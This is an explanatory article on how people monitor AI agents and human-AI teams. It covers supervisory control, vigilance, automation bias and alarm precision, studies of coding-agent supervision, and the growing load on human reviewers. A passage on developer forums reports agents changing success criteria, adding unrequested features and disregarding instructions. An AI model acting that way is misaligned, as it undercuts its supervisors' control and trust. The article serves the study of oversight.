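# How people monitor AI systems and human-AI teams, and how much of that monitoring can be automated

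## What does it mean to monitor an AI system and the team that uses it?

Monitoring means gathering and judging evidence about how well a system, a person or a team is performing. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) need to know whether the AI performs well, whether they themselves judge and rely on it well, and whether people and AI together get better results than either would alone. Engineers who studied automated machinery and psychologists who studied memory developed most of the concepts decades before today's AI systems existed. Monitoring has become more urgent with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between steps. An agent can produce work faster than anyone can read it, so organisations have begun to automate parts of the monitoring.

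### Four things to watch

For example, a storm might cut the power for a day and leave an insurer with several hundred claims for spoiled food. An AI agent drafts a decision on each claim, either to pay a certain sum or to refuse and give a reason. A claims handler then approves the draft, corrects it or takes the claim over.

Some insurers already work much like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Nemo consists of seven AI agents. A planner starts the workflow, a security agent protects the data, and four others confirm that the policy covers the loss, look for a weather event that matches the claim, check for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises the other agents' decisions, and a person reviews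 this AI-written summary and makes the payment decision. Allianz puts the time from filing to this human review at under five minutes.

The most immediate thing the handler can monitor is a single output, the draft on her screen. She can compare it with the policy, the weather record and the customer's receipts, and she finishes monitoring it when the claim closes.

The system's accuracy over time has to be monitored separately, because no single claim file shows it. An agent may be right about one claim and still be wrong about one in ten like it. Its accuracy may also change after the insurer has tested it (engineers call this drift), because customers start to submit other kinds of documents or a supplier updates the underlying model. To measure accuracy, someone has to collect many decisions and find out how the claims ended. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* mentions management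 dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes, so that staff notice deviations early. The company also sends possible rejections to experienced handlers, who may catch claims that the agents would wrongly reject. Customers are unlikely to complain about a wrongful payment, so that kind of error may show up only in the outcome data.

Monitoring also covers the handler's own judgement. Psychologists use the term metacognitive monitoring for judging the quality of one's own knowledge, reasoning or performance. After two hundred sound drafts, a handler may approve the next one without reading it closely, yet feel as careful as she did in the morning. Allianz trains its employees to interpret and challenge AI recommendations. This may well make them better at it, but a handler can't learn from the training how good her judgement is on a given afternoon.

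The third thing to monitor is the result that the handler and the agent reach together. Suppose that the agent alone would decide 92 claims in 100 correctly and the handler alone 88, and that together they get 90 right. The agent has improved the handler's results, but the insurer would have made fewer errors by using the agent alone. The pair lacks complementarity, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the United States military, judges that complementarity will not appear by itself, though people often assume it will. According to the review, it requires that people can understand and predict the AI system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately on the basis of its input, and control it in time.

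### Supervisory control

Engineers call the handler's position supervisory control. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it work and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the work. Roethlisberger and Dickson used the term in 1934 for the division of functions among workers in a production team. It took on its present sense in fields such as undersea engineering, where *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control unmanned vehicles that search for, recover and handle objects under water. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that could work there alone. Supervisory control was a compromise in which a computer on the vehicle would act by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person watched from a distance and occasionally reprogrammed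 it or took the controls.

The difference between monitoring and intervening is easy to see in such a machine. An operator of the period could record a string of commands for a mechanical arm (grip the nut, turn it, pull, test whether it has come free, turn again), start the sequence and watch. Watching did not affect the arm, but pulling the control stick or pressing the stop button did. Sheridan and Johannsen, whom the National Academies quote, wrote in 1976 that the supervisor monitors "to determine whether operations are normal and proceeding as desired", and listed diagnosing difficulties and intervening as further duties. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's role into five functions, one of which is monitoring.

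Monitoring and intervening also have different preconditions. Boardman and Butcher, in work for a NATO group in 2019, listed five things that a person needs for meaningful control of an AI system. Monitoring requires two of them, sufficient understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. Intervening requires the other three, which are freedom of choice, the power to affect the system's behaviour and the time to do so. A handler who spots a wrong refusal but has no authority to reverse it has monitored the agent without providing human oversight, which means monitoring by a person who also has the authority and means to intervene.

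This arrangement is harder to apply to agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical head of a research group whose agent answers dozens of her emails an hour. If she approves every action, she defeats the purpose of delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may recognise a harm only after it has built up from many small steps. The paper concludes that she should set rules and limits beforehand, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her, and revise them after inspecting what happened. The claims handler's task is easier because each claim still leads to a single decision at which a person can stop it.

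### One level that watches another

Psychologists drew a similar distinction when studying how people learn. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split mental processes into two levels. At the object level, a student memorises a list of words, and at the meta-level, the same student keeps track of how the memorising is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, through which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity at the object level.

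The meta-level contains a continually updated model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. Control provides no information by itself. A student who decides to keep studying doesn't learn from that decision whether the studying works, so a system needs a separate monitoring component to correct itself. Nelson and Narens described how a mechanism could have control but no feedback, or could be "spylike", with full information about the system but no influence over it.

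Nelson and Narens do not assume in their model that the upward reports are true. They treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, and studied how introspection distorts as well as what it shows correctly. In one experiment they report, college students had to study each item until they were sure of recalling it with 100% accuracy, but they recalled only 49% on the test. This may be partly because people judge what they have learned by what is still in short-term memory, which predicts recall in the next minute far better than recall at a later exam. Students stop studying when they feel they have mastered the material, whether or not they have, so errors in monitoring become errors in control.

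For the individual handler, the object level is her assessment of the claim, and the meta-level is her sense of how sound that assessment is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes one way that sense can mislead. When people process information easily, their answer is often correct, but in hurried reasoning the same ease creates an illusion of correctness. This seems likely to happen when the handler reads a fluently written draft in a hurry.

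For a machine, the object level is the agent's cycle of planning, calling tools and reading the results. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) argues that most agent designs lack a layer above that cycle to monitor and regulate the whole run. Agents that review their own work usually revise only their latest answer. The paper also finds Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control in current language models. A model's reported confidence correlates with whether it is correct, but the model may still fail to use that signal when it chooses what to do. None of this requires the machine to be conscious. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition functionally, as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and excludes conscious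 introspection.

In a team, the handler is the meta-level for the agent, and her understanding of it can go out of date overnight if the supplier installs a new version. The handler and the agent together are also an object level that someone else has to monitor, but often nobody does. Nelson and Narens mention two department heads who tell each other about their departments, with neither above the other. A handler and an agent that merely pass drafts back and forth are in much the same position, because neither is a meta-level for their joint results. A team leader, an auditor or a program with access to the outcomes has to monitor those results.

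### What an effective team is

Some researchers object to calling people and AI systems a "team". Shneiderman, a computer scientist, prefers to call AI systems tools, because calling them teammates may mislead users about what the systems can do and who is in charge. The National Academies committee kept the word "team" because the members depend on one another to complete a task, but said this does not make them equal in ability, responsibility or authority. The committee also considers a team's performance to be more than an aggregate of individual performances, so separate scores for the handler and the agent cannot replace a measurement of the two together.

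The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) defines team effectiveness as a team's capacity to achieve its goals and objectives, and includes members' satisfaction and willingness to remain together among the outcomes. Most research follows a scheme that McGrath proposed in 1964, in which inputs, such as members' skills and the nature of the task, affect processes, such as communication and coordination, which in turn affect outputs. The psychologist J. Richard Hackman defined the outputs more precisely. According to the summary of his model in OpenStax's *Managing Effective Work Groups*, a group is effective if its product meets the organisation's standards of quantity and quality, if membership helps satisfy members' needs, and if the way they work maintains or improves their capacity to work together on later tasks.

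Team effectiveness covers results, the processes that produce them, and the team's ability to keep working. A claims office that clears its storm backlog by exhausting its handlers, or by letting them forget how to assess a claim without the agent, has produced good results but damaged its ability to produce more. Processes are worth monitoring because results come late (a customer may dispute a refusal months afterwards), but processes are weaker evidence of effectiveness than they look. In *A Normative Model of Work Team Effectiveness*, Hackman (1983) reviewed the research of his day and found that the associations between process and performance were mostly weak or depended heavily on the particular task. He added that some features of how members interact are more a sign of performance problems than a cause.

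### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

A monitor, whether human or software, can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. The hit rate, h, is the share of real faults that it flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of faultless cases that it flags. The two rates need to be read together, because a handler who sends back every draft has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that contain a fault.

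People who receive alarms mostly want to know something else, namely how many of the flagged cases really contain a fault. This is the precision of the alarms. A share b of all cases is faulty and the monitor flags h of those, which gives h×b true alarms; the remaining 1−b are sound and it flags f of them, which gives f×(1−b) false ones. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

h×b / (h×b + f×(1−b))

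Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 drafts, of which 1% are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong drafts and also flags 5% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented and favorable to the checker. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong drafts and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so 90 of its 585 alarms are real, a precision of about 15%.

When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. A good monitor wrongly flags only a small share of the sound cases, but there are so many sound cases that these false alarms outnumber the correct ones.

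With the same checker, precision reaches 50% only when a little over 5% of the drafts are wrong. An insurer that improves its agent will therefore see a larger share of false alarms. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, precision drops from 49% to 15%, even though the checker hasn't changed. To reach 50% precision at a base rate of 1%, the checker would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred sound drafts. At that base rate, though, only 10 of the 9,415 drafts it passes are wrong, about one in a thousand. The same arithmetic applies when the "case" is a week of the agent's work or an hour of the handler's attention.

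### What "automating monitoring" can mean

An insurer that says it has automated its monitoring may mean that software collects the evidence, by logging what the agent did and recording how each claim ended. It may mean that software judges the evidence and concludes that a draft is wrong or that accuracy has fallen. Or it may mean that software decides what to do, such as blocking a payment, withdrawing the agent from service, or passing the case to a person for a decision (escalation). Somebody still has to answer for the decision to the customer, the regulator or a court. Ji and colleagues draw similar lines within AI systems, where monitoring makes information about a condition available, evaluation determines its significance, and control acts on it. They locate accountability in the workflow and institutions around the model.

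Allianz divides decisions between people and software differently across its business. In Project Nemo, agents collect the evidence and do much of the judging, but a claims professional decides on the payout and, according to Allianz, carries the ultimate responsibility. In its German pet insurance, Allianz reports that 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, so software also made the decision on those claims. The person who answers for a decision need not be the one who was monitoring at the time. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an agent to work owes others an account of what it does, regardless of fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

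Monitoring involves four steps: collecting evidence, judging it, deciding what to do, and taking responsibility for the decision. Being able to automate one step doesn't mean people can automate the others. This applies whether they are monitoring a single output, a system's accuracy over time, a person's own judgement, or the results of people and AI working together.

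## What does a person who supervises AI do?

Sheridan divided the work of supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots into five functions, performed in sequence: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Researchers have since observed people supervising AI agents, mostly software developers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. These developers perform all five functions, but they watch the agent work less than one might expect of a supervisor. They put much of their effort into writing instructions beforehand and checking results afterwards.

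### Sheridan's five stages and two loops

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sheridan's stages before revising them. In planning, the first stage, the supervisor works out how the process behaves and what the machine can do, then sets the goals, constraints and overall strategy. In teaching, she turns the plan into commands the machine can execute. With the underwater arm, the plan might be to free a stuck nut, and the teaching would be the recorded commands.

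While the arm moves, the supervisor monitors it and judges whether the work is going as she intended. If it isn't, she intervenes by revising the commands or taking more direct control. Once the job is done, she learns from it by reviewing the main events and her own decisions.

Two loops connect these stages. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching. For example, if the grip slips, the operator records new commands and the arm tries again. The outer loop runs from intervening through learning to planning, and it affects the next job more than the current one. An operator who finds that corroded nuts never unscrew might plan to cut them off next time.

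In Sheridan's scheme, the machine largely carries out what a person has specified. The operator chose the commands, so she knows what correct execution looks like. A coding agent, by contrast, receives a goal in ordinary language and works out which files to read, which commands to run and what to change. Park and colleagues asked how much of Sheridan's scheme still holds for such agents.

### How developers supervise coding agents

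Researchers studied 19 developers who had at least three years of professional or research experience and already used coding agents regularly. Each developer brought a task from a current project that would take about 40 minutes, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or moving a blog to a different database. They worked with their own tools on a video call, sharing their screens and thinking aloud. Afterwards, they drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent, divided it into the stages they saw as distinct, and marked where they had looped. The researchers built a first model of the supervision process from eight sessions and compared it with each of the remaining eleven, which led them to drop one stage and add one loop.

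The final model has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

Planning has become a bigger task. Developers write down the goal, constraints and criteria for success, and often go over the plan several times with the agent or with another AI system that criticises it. Because the agent can act on ordinary language, the finished plan is also its first instruction. One developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching", so the researchers removed teaching as a separate step at the start.

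Once the agent is running, the developer monitors it or leaves it alone and waits. Developers who monitor the agent read its reasoning, follow its commands and file changes, and sometimes send a further instruction without stopping it. While waiting, some developers planned another task or supervised another agent, and one said he did other work or watched YouTube. People switch between monitoring and waiting within a single run. If they notice a fundamental problem, they stop the agent and return to planning.

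When the agent has finished, the developer reviews the result by reading the changed code, running tests and trying out the new feature, usually in several passes. She can correct a fault by teaching, which now means sending a follow-up instruction, or make a manual fix by changing the code herself when that is quicker. She then reviews the work again. Some developers finish by updating assets, which means writing some of what they have learned into files that the agent will read on later tasks. Sheridan's supervisor, by contrast, learned by improving her own understanding.

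Waiting counts as a separate stage because the participants distinguished it from monitoring. An agent can run without input for long enough that its supervisor turns to something else. While she waits, she still has the authority to intervene, but she is no longer collecting the evidence she needs to decide when to do so.

Sheridan counted assessing results as part of monitoring, but the developers treated review as a different activity. One explained that a plan can't capture everything he intends, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and he sees the guesses only in the finished work. An agent's steps may therefore all look sensible while it builds the wrong thing, so someone who watched the whole run would still have to review the result.

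The researchers showed participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, and acknowledge that this may have influenced what they drew. Waiting and review are the least likely to result from this influence, since Sheridan's scheme has neither as a separate stage. The short tasks are a more serious limitation, because forty minutes leaves little time for waiting, and developers who leave agents running for hours may divide their time quite differently. The study also did not measure how many faults developers caught this way.

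### What makes supervision hard, and how developers cope

Park and colleagues then applied their model to discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums between May and August 2026, used a language model to screen them, and kept the 102 threads with the most material on supervision. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages, each about one of the seven stages. Of these, 366 were about review and 73 were about monitoring. What people write about may not match how they spend their time, but the counts suggest that developers find more to discuss in finished work than in watching an agent run.

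The researchers identified three demands that recur throughout a task. The first is to keep the agent's work in line with what the developer wanted. Agents change the criteria for success, add features nobody requested, or stall. Correcting them can make this worse, because an agent may start to build on its own earlier assumptions over a long session. The second is to check the quality of code that already works, since code can pass every test and still be repetitive and hard to maintain. The third is to keep understanding a program the developer did not write. Some developers read the code mainly for this reason, and one periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

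Developers respond to these demands by concentrating their effort in planning, hoping to have less to watch and correct later. They state what the agent must not do, list the files it may change, and define in advance what counts as finished. Some have the agent ask them questions until it has no more. Others get separate plans from two models and look for gaps where the plans disagree.

They also turn corrections they keep repeating into records and tools they can reuse. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent had made. Another got tired of writing the same review comments and built a program that automatically checks for the faults they described. Some developers also write notes for themselves, such as a record of the current state of the work and the next steps before they take a break.

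The third strategy is to hand part of the supervision to other agents or to simple software. Developers described agents that detect when another agent is stuck, and pairs in which one agent reviews the other's code and returns it until no problems remain. Some choose a reviewing model from a different company than the one that wrote the code, because they expect it to miss different problems. Others run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Developers use hooks for checks that must never be skipped. Hooks are small programs that run automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work, for example to test the code after every edit. A written instruction is less dependable because the agent may disregard it as the session grows longer.

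Few developers in these threads hand over everything. One built a relay that passes messages between two agents but freezes and alerts him when something unusual happens. Others let agents catch the obvious mistakes, then read what remains themselves. Handing review to an agent also creates work, because someone has to decide what the agent looks for, what happens when it finds a problem, and when the cycle of corrections ends.

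The threads include enthusiastic claims for these methods, such as that agents given a good plan can run for days and return clean code. Nobody has checked these claims, and the selection favoured people who think hard about supervision. Park and colleagues leave future studies to test whether more planning reduces later correction and whether delegated review improves the code.

### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

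Usage records cover far more people than interviews can, though in less depth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on full auto-approval, which lets Claude Code act without approval from either the user or a classifier.

Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

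Approving each step and interrupting are both ways to supervise an agent. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approval, interrupting is her main way of stopping the agent during a turn. Auto-approval can therefore lead to more interruptions, even though growing trust alone should reduce them. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee agents and have not necessarily stopped overseeing them.

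Part of the change has less flattering possible explanations. Everyone starts with manual approval, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning but taken a while to find the setting. Others may have tired of repeated approvals. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who stop after 20. An agent that no longer pauses for approval may also work longer at a stretch, which gives its user more time to interrupt.

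The records cannot show whether users interrupted at the right moments. With an interruption rate of 9%, users could be catching most errors or very few. To calculate the share they catch, someone would have to know in which turns the agent was going wrong, including the turns that nobody interrupted. Many interruptions also have little to do with faults. When Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

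Anthropic's figures for its own staff include a measure of results. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A more capable agent could explain both changes, even if supervision did not improve.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Answering these questions is also part of the supervisor's work, and how many she has to answer depends on how many agents she runs.

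### When the agents wait for the person

The most detailed figures on people who run many agents come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (Financial Express) adds that agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March, and that the ratio in the research departments was 19 to one.

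These agents nevertheless spend most of their time idle. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. The share can be this high even when nobody is slow to reply. An agent that works for 45 seconds, the median turn in Anthropic's February analysis, and then waits three minutes for a reply is idle 80% of the time. A session left open overnight presumably counts as waiting too, so the figure probably includes many hours when nobody was at work. The software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

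The time it would take to read the agents' output is stronger evidence that human attention has become scarce. The study estimated this time from the average amount of text per session and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

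Nobody needs to read everything agents write, since much of it is intermediate text that is of no interest once the task is finished. But checking a contract or a piece of code takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute. By this estimate, an engineer at Anthropic can't monitor her agents by reading all their output, so she has to choose what to read or have software choose for her.

Employees respond by building and running the arrangements that keep agents under control, which the study calls meta-work. Inc. Russia reports that meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and an agent that reviews another's output. These closely resemble the strategies in the Reddit threads. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026)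 describes an April 2026 staff survey in which 20% of employees said that their work had shifted from doing tasks to "managing Claudes".

Supervisors have to sort the requests because agents are bad at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box and a bleeding finger in the same tone. Hochstein connects this with a paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues on what automation needs to be a "team player". One requirement is that an agent can observe the people it works with and infer what they are trying to do. Without that ability, an agent can't tell whether its question is worth an interruption, so the supervisor has to look at every request to find out which ones matter.

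The figures for legal, finance and marketing staff are useful because most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software engineering. In Anthropic's February analysis, nearly half of the actions that customers' agents took through its API were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic's office staff now have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, compile to-do lists from messages and prepare notes for meetings. Financial Express reports that the number of contracts processed per legal employee roughly tripled between December 2025 and May 2026.

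Office staff may find review harder than developers do, even with less to read. A developer can run a test to see whether the code works, but Park and colleagues point out that much knowledge work has no such definite check and that its goals are often vaguer. The division of labour may also differ. A developer plans, teaches and reviews by herself, whereas the claims professional in Allianz's Project Nemo reviews the agents' conclusions in a workflow that is already set up.

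All these figures describe the use of AI agents at one company, which sells those agents and has reorganised its work around AI. The authors are two economists at Anthropic, a professor at MIT and an employee of the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. They combined internal data with 17 interviews and caution that many of Anthropic's practices can't be replicated across the economy.

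### More code for the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study by outside researchers of what happened to review at a medium-sized software firm that buys its AI tools. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for checking before the changes are added to the shared program.

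The firm reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the firm attributed about 90% of them to AI. The pull requests had also grown larger, so developers had not reached the goal just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The main estimate from He et al. is that AI increased pull requests per developer by a factor of about 1.5.

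The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times (the firm also had more active developers), while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People still reviewed more pull requests than before. But if the percentages and the total start from the same baseline, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

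Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half, while the total number of pull requests grew much larger. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading, and the additional work exceeded it. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it closely or only glanced at it, and the records don't show which.

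The data do not suggest that people are careless with code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were no less likely than the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. The problem seems to be more the volume of code than whether AI wrote it.

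*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public software projects. It examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, about the same share as before coding agents. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and how they worked before.

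At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the lighter review did no visible damage to code quality. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the code may have needed less checking. But these measures don't cover outages, defects that surface months later or code that has become hard to maintain, so He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

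## How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Because usage records don't show how many faults people miss, researchers often plant faults and count how many of them people catch. They studied radar operators in the 1940s, then pilots, and more recently doctors who use AI. In these experiments, people catch fewer faults after watching for a long time, while busy with another task, once a machine has suggested an answer, or when faults are rare. Someone who supervises agents may face all four conditions within a few hours.

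### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers watched their screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate the sweep of a radar. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps across a plain white background and had to report its rare double jumps.

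Mackworth's observers got worse quickly at first and then more slowly over the two-hour session. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the drop in accuracy at about 10% after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. It is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

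Researchers still disagree about why observers' performance declines. The observer may become less sensitive to the difference between a double jump and an ordinary step. She may see the difference as well as before but become more cautious about reporting it. Or her attention may lapse, so that she stops looking at the clock for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when one team concluded that observers had become more cautious and another that they had become less sensitive. In some more recent analyses cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, caution and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decline, but lower sensitivity did not.

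An observer who has grown cautious or looked away can recover quickly. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminders to double-check an AI system's answers may therefore do little for someone who has been reviewing them for half an hour.

Reading insurance claims is a different task from watching a clock hand, and the results for complicated tasks conflict. Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once and found that their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed signals throughout. The National Academies chapter calls the problem "perplexing". The effect of pace is clearer. People detect fewer signals, and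 detect them more slowly, when the events they must inspect come faster. Reviewing a stream of quick, near-identical approval requests probably resembles watching Mackworth's clock more than reviewing a long contract does.

### Steady automation

Mackworth's observers did all the detecting themselves, whereas in an automated cockpit a machine looks for faults and the pilot checks that it hasn't missed any. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reproduced this arrangement with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The percentage of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

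After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine varied in reliability. In a second experiment, participants had nothing to do but monitor, and they detected malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. Complacency in this sense therefore comes from dividing attention. Busy people look less often at what a machine seems to be handling, which is sensible most of the time, and a change in the machine's reliability gives them a reason to look again.

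Developers who start an agent and turn to other work are like the busy participants. An employer could give someone the sole job of watching the agents, but the flight simulator sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and a longer watch might bring back Mackworth's problem. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it.

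### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of a warning, even when other available evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. A claims handler makes an error of commission if she refuses a claim on the agent's advice when the policy on her screen covers it. She makes an error of omission if she pays a claim based on an altered receipt because the fraud check did not flag it.

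Both kinds occurred among professional pilots in flight simulators. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. In another experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, though they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

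Radiologists are also much less accurate when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

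The study compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right alone. Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Some of this may be deference to advice of any kind. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. The lack of a warning can also mislead people, which is harder to explain as deference to a colleague's opinion. Faulty prompts from older cancer-detection software led radiologists to miss cancers that they had recognised when they read the same images without it.

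### Rare faults

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a laboratory imitation of baggage screening, in which volunteers searched for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

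A 1960s vigilance experiment described by Klein and Feltmate points to the reason. Observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one disk was slightly larger. The share of trials with a target ranged from 2% to 36% across groups, and both hits and false alarms increased with that share. Observers could tell the disks apart equally well across groups, but they were readier to report a target when they expected one.

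Human checkers catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer, so the calculation for rare faults in the first section, which used a constant hit rate, is too optimistic for them. If an insurer improves its agent, its handlers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

The insurer still ends up with fewer missed errors. With the miss rates from the baggage experiment, 10,000 cases would contain 350 missed targets at a prevalence of 50% and 30 at a prevalence of 1%. The checker is about four times as likely to miss any given target at the lower prevalence, but there are only one-fiftieth as many targets. The low-prevalence effect is mainly dangerous when someone treats the checker as a reliable last defence against a rare and very serious error.

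### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation itself tends to create these conditions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator less reliable than a machine, but they leave the operator to do the parts they could not automate and to make sure the machine works. The operator must then judge a system that they installed because it does the task better than she can.

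An operator who used to run the plant by hand also stops practising when her job becomes monitoring. She keeps her skill for a while, but eventually she may be no better than a beginner. The machine usually hands over control when something unusual has happened and the task needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than before. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because they give people the fewest chances to learn on the job.

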